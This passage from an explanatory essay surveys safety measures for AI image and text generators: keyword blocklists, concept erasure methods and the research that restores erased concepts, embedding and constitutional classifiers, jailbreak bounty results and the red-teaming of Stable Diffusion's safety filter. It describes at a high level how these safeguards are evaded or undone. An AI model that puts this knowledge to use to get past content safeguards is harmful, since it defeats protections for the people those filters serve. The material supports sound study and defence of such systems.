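The harm from a wrong block also varies. Midjourney temporarily locked some people out after they used its banned anatomical terms, which is much worse than an error message. OpenAI suspended DALL·E 2 accounts automatically, but staff reviewed each suspension and restored access if it was unjustified. Human review makes a cautious filter easier to defend, at least while there are few enough cases to check.

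An average block rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. A list that blocks 1% of all harmless prompts might block most of what a midwife needs for a set of teaching materials. The tool is then useless to the midwife, even if other users never notice the filter.

The defence therefore works best for narrow entries that people with harmless intentions almost never type. Suppose a list contains only coded terms for child abuse material, catches 60% of harmful prompts and matches one harmless prompt in 100,000. Even if only 0.01% of prompts were harmful, it would make 60 correct blocks and about 10 wrong ones per million prompts, a precision of 86%. Blocking "placenta" could never come close to that precision, however serious the harm Midjourney wanted to prevent, because nearly everyone who types the word wants a picture of a placenta.

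## Removing a concept from the model

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, style or kind of content. Microsoft's block on "pro choice" and "pro life", by contrast, left its image model unchanged. If erasing a politician works, the model shouldn't be able to draw them, whether the request uses their name, a misspelling or a description.

One way to remove a concept from an image model is to leave pictures of it out of the training data. Stability AI did this with explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested the model with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering had roughly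 halved the problem, but retraining is too expensive to repeat for every new unwanted concept, so researchers have looked for ways to edit a finished model.

### Training the model away from a concept

The method that Gandikota and colleagues propose, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy's noise estimates towards this target:

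ε(xₜ, c, t) ← ε₀(xₜ, t) − η [ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)]

Here xₜ is an unfinished picture at step t, and c is the embedding of the concept's name. ε is the copy's estimate of the noise in the picture, and ε₀ is the original model's estimate. The original model makes its estimate either with c or without any text, and the square bracket is how much including the name changes that estimate. η (eta) sets how strongly the training pushes the copy in the opposite direction.

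Suppose a developer wants to erase Van Gogh's style. In each training step, the copy begins a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway. The original model, which doesn't change, then estimates the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once without text and once with the name. If one of the thousands of numbers in an estimate is 0.5 without text and 0.7 with the name, the name adds 0.2. With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. At first the copy gives 0.7, like the original, so the training program adjusts the copy's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to bring its estimate slightly closer to 0.3. ESD repeats this 1,000 times. Afterwards, asking for a Van Gogh works much like using his name as a negative prompt.

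The formula follows from a simple aim, which is to make each picture less probable the more clearly it shows the concept:

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

P₀(x) is the probability that the original model produces picture x, and P₀(c | x) is the probability that label c fits that picture. Take two equally probable pictures, one with an 80% chance of counting as a Van Gogh and the other with a 10% chance. With η = 1, the division makes the first picture one eighth as probable as the second. Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction. A diffusion model's noise estimate corresponds to the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, so the training target can express the subtraction in terms of noise estimates.

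The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention, a set of layers that match words with parts of the image. A version called ESD-x trains only these layers. It hardly affects other painters, but it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him, so the result still depends partly on wording, which removing the concept was meant to avoid. ESD-u trains the other layers, so it weakens the style even when the prompt doesn't name him, but it also changes the styles of painters the developer wanted to keep.

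On the prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a reduction of 83%. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but the model's accuracy at drawing unrelated objects fell by 34% instead of 7%. Some concepts were also hard to remove. After the researchers erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, down from 74%. In some of them, ESD had removed the crosses but not the building.

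### Editing the weights with a formula

Training takes time, and a company may want to remove many concepts. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly instead of training the model. UCE changes the matrices that convert text embeddings for use in cross-attention. One matrix affects which parts of the picture a word influences, and another affects what the word contributes there.

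For each matrix, UCE looks for the new version W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ rᵢ‖² (concepts to erase) + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖² (concepts to preserve)

W₀ is the original matrix. Each cᵢ is the embedding of a concept to erase, rᵢ is the embedding of its replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name, and each cⱼ is the embedding of a concept to preserve. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between two outputs. The first part is small if an erased name now gives the output its replacement used to give, and the second is small if preserved names give the same outputs as before.

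This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, so a formula gives the best answer:

W = (Σ W₀ rᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The ᵀ means the embedding is written as a row, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse, which is the matrix equivalent of division. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows what the two parts do. Let "Van Gogh" be (1, 0), "art" (0, 1) and "Monet" (1, 1). The original matrix has two weights, 4 and 1, so its output is 4 times the first number plus the second. The developer wants "Van Gogh" to give the same output as "art", which is 1.

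| What the developer lists | New weights | Output for "Van Gogh" | Output for "Monet" | Output for "art" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 4, 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Erase Van Gogh | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Erase Van Gogh, preserve Monet | 1, 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Erase Van Gogh, preserve Monet and art | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Erasing Van Gogh alone also changes Monet, because the two embeddings have the same first number. Preserving Monet solves this but changes "art", which the developer forgot to list. With all three on the lists, two weights cannot satisfy three conditions, and the best compromise misses each target by 1. Van Gogh is then only partly erased, and Monet is slightly damaged. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes it much easier to satisfy many conditions at once, but the conditions for names with similar embeddings still conflict.

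In the second row, many pairs of weights would have worked equally well, and the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. The example uses the pair closest to the original. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, writes the objective with a third term that guarantees an answer and also helps preserve other concepts.

Gandikota and colleagues compared UCE with ESD-u by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the objects in 78.2% of the model's pictures. Afterwards, it recognised the erased object in 2.6% of UCE's pictures and 12.6% of ESD-u's. For the nine objects that were not erased, its accuracy was 79.8% with UCE and 63.2% with ESD-u.

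### Steering without changing the weights

Some methods intervene while the model is generating each picture, without changing its weights. Negative prompts are the simplest example, and Safe Latent Diffusion similarly steers the picture away from a text description of unwanted content.

An operator can switch such guidance on or off for each request, or change its strength, without editing the model. In the ESD study, guidance was less effective than changing the weights. Thirteen people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Images from the unmodified model scored 3.21 on average. Negative prompts lowered this to 2.22, Safe Latent Diffusion to 2.00, and ESD-x, which changes the weights, to 1.12.

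Researchers are still developing guidance methods. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies one to broad categories such as hate and violence, which can look very different across pictures. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also changes no weights and aims to remove a character, style or celebrity with less effect on everything else.

### Politicians and cartoon characters

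Zhang and colleagues also tested nine erasure and guidance methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the risky-prompt benchmark on which a keyword blocklist did so well. For political figures, UCE cut the risk ratio from 0.914 to 0.239, and SPEED, another method that edits weights, cut it to 0.201. These are large reductions, but at a risk ratio of 0.2, one prompt in five still gave a risky picture within two attempts. The keyword blocklist did slightly better.

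The results for cartoon characters were much worse. UCE lowered the risk ratio from 0.826 to only 0.545. With SPEED the ratio was 0.854, slightly higher than with no defence, so SPEED probably had no effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to variety, since copyrighted images include many unrelated characters and a single character can appear in many forms.

Methods that retrain parts of the model did better on the characters but reduced image quality. The researchers measured this loss with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistical features of two sets of images and is higher when they differ more. TRCE reduced the risk ratio for characters to 0.157, with an FID of 22.5. MACE reduced it to 0.281, with an FID of 41.9. RECE, which, like UCE, edits weights by formula, left the model unusable.

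Stronger protection did not always damage the model more. For political figures, SPEED had a lower risk ratio than UCE and a much lower FID (11.2 compared with 29.6). No method was best for every category, so a company with several kinds of unwanted content might need several methods and would have to check how they interact.

### Erasing many concepts

A blocklist can hold thousands of entries, but erasure methods have had trouble with far fewer. In the UCE study, the researchers erased varying numbers of artists from a set of 1,000 while trying to preserve the rest, then measured image quality on ordinary prompts. With 100 artists erased, the FID was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. With 500 erased, it was 72.4, and the images no longer matched their prompts well. The researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum number of artists to keep its general abilities.

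Later methods are faster and may handle more concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that can make over 1,000 changes to a model at once. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, with little damage to the model's ability to depict other celebrities. That is quicker than updating a blocklist in Microsoft's cloud service, though a company would also have to test and install the edited model.

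Companies also discover problems one at a time. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, removed up to ten styles from recent image models, either together or one after another. UCE did noticeably worse when removing them one after another, because errors accumulated with each edit. A company could avoid this by reapplying the whole list to the original model whenever it adds a name.

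### Erased concepts that come back

Researchers have repeatedly recovered erased concepts by searching for unusual inputs or altering the model's internal calculations. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) uses such tests to examine whether erasure removes knowledge or only keeps the model from using it. The paper distinguishes avoidance, in which the concept's name no longer prompts the model to produce it, from destruction, in which the model is unlikely to produce the concept at all.

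The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, first with an ordinary prompt and then after an automated search for an input that would restore it.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | After the search | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
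| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful with ordinary prompts. The search recovered most of what UCE and ESD-x had apparently erased, so those methods mostly steer the model away from the concept without removing it. STEREO looks for inputs that restore the concept and trains the model against them, while gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at producing the concept. Both resisted the search much better, but they also badly damaged the model's ability to draw other things.

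Even STEREO did not remove the concept completely. In another test, the original model made the first ten of 50 steps towards a picture, and the edited model finished it. The erased concept was recognisable in 62% of pictures with UCE, 21% with STEREO and only 3% with gradient ascent.

These tests require access to the model's weights or to unfinished pictures, which users of a commercial service don't have, but erased concepts can also return when somebody uses different words. *EMMA* (2025) tested five recent erasure methods and concluded that none fully removed a concept, because erased concepts often reappeared when the prompt described them without naming them. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), methods that rely on text remain tied to the prompts the developer used for the erasure.

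Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased ten objects, such as "cat", then tested prompts with the erased words and with related words such as "kitten". After UCE, a classifier still recognised the object in 41.8% of pictures for the erased words and 68.3% for the related words. For ESD, the figures were 24.5% and 50.5%. Receler, which trains the model against difficult prompts, did much better, with 8.1% and 20%. UCE did far worse than in the study that introduced it, possibly because the prompts were more varied and the classifier was different.

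Users could often get around UCE and ESD, then, the same way they get around a blocklist, by choosing another word, though it works for a different reason. The edit applies to an embedding instead of a string, so nearby embeddings also change. That is an advantage over a blocklist, but the embedding of a description can be far enough from the erased one to escape the edit.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of erased concepts inside edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how a concept affected the original model's internal calculations, then added a small part of that effect to the edited model without changing the prompt or the weights. This often restored objects and nudity. Cats reappeared in more than 60% of tests with five of the six erasure methods, and in 10% with the sixth, ESD-u. Most art styles and copyrighted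 characters returned much less often. Monet's style never did, and Pikachu appeared in at most 25% of tests.

These results show that a model can stop producing a concept while its remaining machinery for drawing it still works. They do not prove that the edited models still contained cats, because the added signal came from the original model and might have supplied the missing information, as the researchers acknowledge. A person who has the original model would also have no need for the procedure.

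### Damage to related concepts

Concepts share features, so removing one can damage similar ones. *CRCE* (2025) points out that ESD's training target involves only the concept to erase and does nothing to protect related ones. UCE takes a list of concepts to preserve, but the developer has to think of them.

Amara and colleagues tested five methods on more than 100 concepts, chosen to include close relatives of the erased ones. After they erased "koala", some edited models could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly. Erasing the painter Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concepts that should have survived.

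| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% |

UCE did the least damage but was the worst at removing the objects it was meant to erase. Receler was the best at removing them, but after it erased one artist's style, the styles of similar artists survived in fewer than a quarter of pictures. That makes it a poor choice for a company that wants to satisfy one artist's complaint without losing similar styles.

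Erasing a concept also made pictures of other concepts worse. Eleven people compared pictures from the original model with pictures from models edited by UCE or AdvUnlearn, using only concepts that the edits were not meant to erase. They generally preferred the original model's pictures for quality and saw fewer distortions in them. The participants all came from the researchers' institution, but automated scores showed the same pattern.

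Adding similar concepts to the list of concepts to preserve helped only partly. When the researchers erased "cat" and gradually added relatives such as "tiger" and "panther" to this list, the relatives improved but kept some distortions, and "cat" began to return. Erasing related terms together, such as a concept and its synonyms, removed the target more thoroughly than erasing a single word and distorted the remaining concepts less.

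*EMMA* warns that erasure may also amplify gender and ethnic biases in a model's pictures, and recommends checking their demographic balance. A developer who checks only whether the erased person has disappeared would miss this effect.

### Methods that aim for both

Newer methods are designed to resist rewording without losing so much else. *TEA* (2026) retrains the text encoder, which converts the prompt into embeddings. Fewer than 1% of pictures still showed a recognisable target, whether TEA erased one, five or ten celebrities. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 89.7% with one person erased to 82.6% with ten. This tradeoff is much better than the one in the artist tests, though the two studies used different concepts and measurements.

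A low recognition rate isn't enough, because in the same experiments some competing methods achieved one partly by drawing no face at all. GLoCE adds a small separate module for each erased person. It left pictures of other celebrities almost unchanged, but with five or ten people erased, 5.2% of pictures still showed a recognisable target.

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Kumar and colleagues designed a method called BLOCK for newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. These models pass the text embeddings through a small layer before they reach the part that makes the picture. BLOCK replaces this layer with a network that does the same job using features that are easier to separate. To erase a concept, it finds the features that the concept's name activates and changes them to give the same output as an empty prompt. Preparing the replacement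 takes 10 to 100 minutes, depending on the model, and erasing each concept then takes about a second.

BLOCK was more robust than UCE, but far from secure. In one automated attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 58% of attempts produced unwanted content from the original model, compared with 43% after UCE and 25% after BLOCK. On another benchmark, nudity detections in Flux's pictures fell from 605 to 173 with UCE and to 153 with BLOCK.

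The unmodified Flux produced the art style requested in the prompt only 32% of the time, so about 68% of its pictures would have passed a test for whether the style had been erased. After UCE, 67% passed, so UCE evidently did little or nothing to styles on that model. BLOCK raised the score to 89%. Both methods worked well on objects, which Flux normally draws reliably.

### Who chooses the names, and who can undo the change

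Concept erasure still requires someone to decide what to remove. ESD starts from a name or short phrase, and UCE starts from two lists. If a developer forgets a politician, that politician stays in the model, just as a forgotten name gets past a blocklist. The developer also has to add the names of new candidates before the next election.

Erasure is also less flexible than a blocklist. An operator can exempt a newspaper from a name blocklist, but an edited model can't draw an erased politician for anyone, so the operator would need to run a second, unedited copy. A person who types an erased name usually gets a different picture and no error message, much as with prompt rewriting. These are good reasons for a company that runs the model on its own servers to prefer filters, which users can't switch off there and which don't damage unrelated pictures.

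The case for erasure is much stronger when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, because erasure changes the weights themselves and leaves no separate component for users to delete. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could easily disable it because the code was public. They can just as easily delete a blocklist, a classifier or the code for Safe Latent Diffusion.

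Lu and colleagues' results show that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues were too optimistic in 2023 when they claimed that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent ESD. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which a small amount of further training brought erased concepts back, and people who download open models routinely train them further. Kumar and colleagues say users can also undo some earlier methods by swapping in another text encoder, which would presumably work against *TEA* as well. A user who had the original layer could put it back to undo BLOCK, which Kumar and colleagues describe as impossible to remove. The originals of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are already public, so erasure protects an open model only if the developer applies it before the first release.

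Companies have published little about whether they use these methods. OpenAI's reports on its image generators emphasise refusals, rewriting and classifiers, which suit a service that runs on the company's own servers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt, an open model, has safety constraints in its weights. It produced explicit pornography for 21% of the relevant prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its pictures often contradicted the prompt. But leaving pornography out of the training data could have had the same effect.

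Amara and colleagues, including researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, concluded in 2025 that erased models were "not yet ready for deployment". They based this on five methods applied to Stable Diffusion, and newer methods have since reduced the damage. Whether an erased model is good enough also depends on the alternative. A hosted service can instead use filters that don't affect picture quality, but for an open model the realistic alternative may be a filter that users soon delete.

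## Classifiers that judge the request or the result

A company that runs a model on its own servers can improve the filter instead of changing the model. The better filters use trained models to compare meanings, so they can catch wordings that nobody thought to list. Their mistakes, however, are harder to predict than those of a string match.

### Listing concepts instead of words

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for image generators that, like a blocklist, accepts new entries without retraining. The operator writes a list of concepts, such as "murder", and the filter converts each one into an embedding. It then measures each prompt's cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from every concept on the list and blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold.

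Suppose the filter blocks any prompt whose distance from a listed word is below 0.5, and the list contains "murder" and "fascism". A prompt about a man gunned down outside a bank might be 0.3 from "murder" and 0.9 from "fascism". The filter blocks it because it is close enough to "murder", although the prompt contains neither word.

Ordinary embeddings work poorly for this because the embedding of a prompt reflects everything in it. If the prompt also describes the bank, the weather and the man's coat, the killing is only a small part of the meaning. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer after the text encoder. For each concept on the list, this layer gives more weight to the words in the prompt related to it.

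To train the layer, the researchers had a language model write prompts about 578 harmful concepts, then rewrite each one to remove only the harm. "A man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". Training moved the embedding of the harmful sentence towards "murder" and the harmless one away from it. With these pairs in the training data, the filter rated a harmful prompt containing a synonym as closer to a listed concept than a harmless prompt 91% of the time. Without them, it did so 61% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

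The researchers then tested the filters on 145 concepts that they had left out of training, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how often each filter classified a prompt correctly.

| Filter | Prompt uses the listed word | Prompt uses a synonym | Prompt uses an invented string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (substring match) | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
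| Language model, no list | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The plain word list was the most accurate filter when the prompt contained a listed word. With synonyms, it did slightly worse than guessing because it flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones, while Latent Guard's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. Latent Guard also handled the invented strings, which an automated method had chosen to have nearly the same embedding as the original word. These strings are meaningless to a person, but they only work on the image model if their embeddings are close to the forbidden meaning, and Latent Guard measures that closeness.

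The language model did even better on the invented strings, but it took 0.38 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard compared a prompt with 578 concepts in about a millisecond.

Someone still has to write Latent Guard's list of concepts. On a set of prompts collected by other researchers, Latent Guard was 79% accurate with all 578 concepts and 60% accurate with half of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that an operator could add a new president's name after an election. But names may be a hard case, since research on concept erasure found that a description can have quite a different embedding from the name it replaces. Even 87% accuracy would be too low for most products. Because harmful prompts are rare, if a classifier blocked just 10% of harmless prompts, nearly every prompt it blocked would be harmless. The operator would have to make it block fewer prompts, and it would then miss more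 harmful ones.

### Written rules and a trained judge

A language model can weigh context that a list of concepts leaves out, such as who is asking and for what purpose. The simplest way to use one as a filter is to give it a policy and a request and ask whether the request breaks the policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead trains language models specifically for this job.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses classifiers to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that defines permitted and restricted categories. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every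 category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and disguises some of them using known ways around safeguards. Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

After each token Claude writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if that estimate is too high. To the user, this looks much like a blocklist cutting off a reply, but the classifier's decision depends on all the text so far instead of a single string.

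Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards for nearly every question on a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so one lucky answer would not help much. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and set ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

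The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then trained lighter classifiers with a constitution about chemical weapons and tested them automatically. The guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% when it relied on its own training. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute required by 23.7%. However, it was the prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks, so Sharma and colleagues did not show that a single system could be both that robust and that practical.

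### Making the judge cheaper

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported weaknesses in this design. A classifier that checks only the prompt can miss a forbidden request scattered in pieces through a long, harmless text, and one that checks only the answer can miss a harmful answer that uses innocent words in place of dangerous ones. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' strict proof does not cover filters of this kind.

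Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, it scored 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues still consider such attacks worrying, because the difference between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that lowers accuracy less.

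The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Anthropic looked for ways to use it less. One is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. It is acceptable for the first classifier to raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

The classifier that needs the least computation is a linear probe. A language model calculates thousands of internal numbers to write each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. According to estimates by Cunningham and colleagues for a medium-sized open model, the probe needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate classifier. During training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming token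 does not count as evidence that the whole exchange is harmful, whereas one alarming word is enough to trigger a keyword blocklist.

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores. Anthropic tested it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

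| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly costs much less to run. If the old design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

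The improvement in robustness is less certain, because testers found so few failures. If the final system were only as robust as the exchange classifier, there would still be about a 50% chance of testers finding at most one failure in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also changed the forbidden questions and the payments between some rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the reward programme had found some for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

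The reduction in refusals also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the designs that were simpler or needed less compute refused less than the final one. They do not report how many of the refused requests were harmful. Even if none were, the system would have wrongly refused only one request in 2,000, which is a very small inconvenience in return for protection against weapons of mass destruction.

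### Where the company draws the line

That low rate reflects the choice of subject as well as the quality of the classifier, since very few people ask how to make nerve gas. In June 2026 Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate. The model could really help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company preferred to release it with a crude filter than delay it for weeks or months.

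Users with harmless questions about lab results or symptoms were therefore wrongly flagged, like people who typed "placenta" into Midjourney. But the product usually passed these questions to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing, so users still got an answer. This is a sensible way to reduce the harm from false positives, and any company with a safer model to fall back on can use it.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model, so professional biologists benefited much less than patients and students.

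Anthropic had also needed an emergency fix soon after the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded by restricting exports of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier by the end of June. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Users of Bing Image Creator had seen a similar side effect in late 2023. The fix took up to two and a half weeks, far longer than adding a blocklist entry, but a list of words could hardly have detected the behaviour.

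Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". It says on its current help page that classifiers still check every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and that it is trying to reduce false positives further.

### A list that looks at pictures

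The first publicly downloadable version of Stable Diffusion had a filter that checked the finished picture instead of the prompt. The developers did not document the filter, so in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code what it did.

The filter uses CLIP, a model that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so software can compare a picture directly with a word such as "nudity". The filter compares each new picture with 17 concepts and replaces the picture with a black one if its similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold. If the picture resembles any of three further concepts, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds for that picture.

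The developers published the embeddings of the concepts but not the words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by calculating embeddings for many candidates and looking for matches, much as Dolan-Gavitt had done with the hashes in GitHub Copilot. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three extra concepts referred to children. The filter did not cover violence, gore or pictures of real people. It was in effect a blocklist of 17 entries that were compared with pictures by meaning.

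It also missed some of the sexual pictures it was meant to catch. When a picture contained many other things, its embedding reflected all of them and moved away from the listed concept. Latent Guard's extra layer addresses the same problem in prompts. For pictures, Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the image and checking each part.

The filter's false positives included 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Nobody had put Trump on the list, but CLIP happened to place pictures of him near one of the sexual concepts. An operator can find a bad entry on a blocklist by reading the list, but this kind of error shows up only when somebody tries the right picture.

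*CuRSE-Bench* tested this filter more recently on pictures generated from 1,680 standard harmful prompts. The filter let through 93.3% of the pictures overall, but only 35.8% of those in the sexual content category. It was built to catch only sexual content, which it does moderately well, and it gave almost no protection to developers who relied on it for anything else.

### Unsafe pictures and wrongful refusals

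OpenAI's filters for its newer image generators cover many more subjects. When OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4o's image generator, letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the filters, caused about five more wrongful refusals for each unsafe picture it prevented. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the ratio was about one to one.

The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports, by subject, how OpenAI's language-model filters did on prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The table covers one of the two models in the release. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of prompts that got past the filters, out of those that did not end in a safe picture.

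| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Share that got past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 5% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

The overall figure of about 1% is so low partly because most of the prompts led to a harmless picture anyway. The filters were very good at stopping sexual pictures. They did worse on wrongdoing, a category that covers both violent and nonviolent offences. Of the wrongdoing prompts that were blocked or produced a prohibited picture, more than a fifth produced a prohibited picture. The true share that the filters missed could be higher, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

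Images 2.0, the previous version, showed a prohibited picture for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a later version, Images 2.6.

### Protecting a person instead of a name

A name blocklist misses politicians whom users describe without naming, and it blocks their namesakes. A filter that recognises faces could avoid both mistakes.

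Face matching works much like other embedding comparisons. A trained model converts a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. An output filter can convert every face in a new picture this way, compare the lists with those in a register of protected people, and block the picture if any pair is similar enough.

False matches become more likely as the register grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the register contains 10,000 people, a picture of an invented person has about a 1% chance of matching somebody. With a million people on the register, the chance is about 63%. The company would have to require a closer match, and would then miss more pictures of the people on the register, especially drawings and caricatures. It would also have to store a facial record of everyone it protects,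 and some of them may dislike that more than the risk of a fake.

Companies also have to decide what happens to people who do nothing. OpenAI's opt-out form for its image generator leaves them unprotected. Sora's rule that people must register their likeness before it can be used is much better for someone who has never heard of the product, but it works only if the software can tell when a video shows a real person who has not registered.

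Opt-out forms work better for people with staff. A senator's office can keep track of new image generators and send each company a request, but a candidate for a school board probably can't. Opting out also has no effect on an open model that a stranger runs at home.

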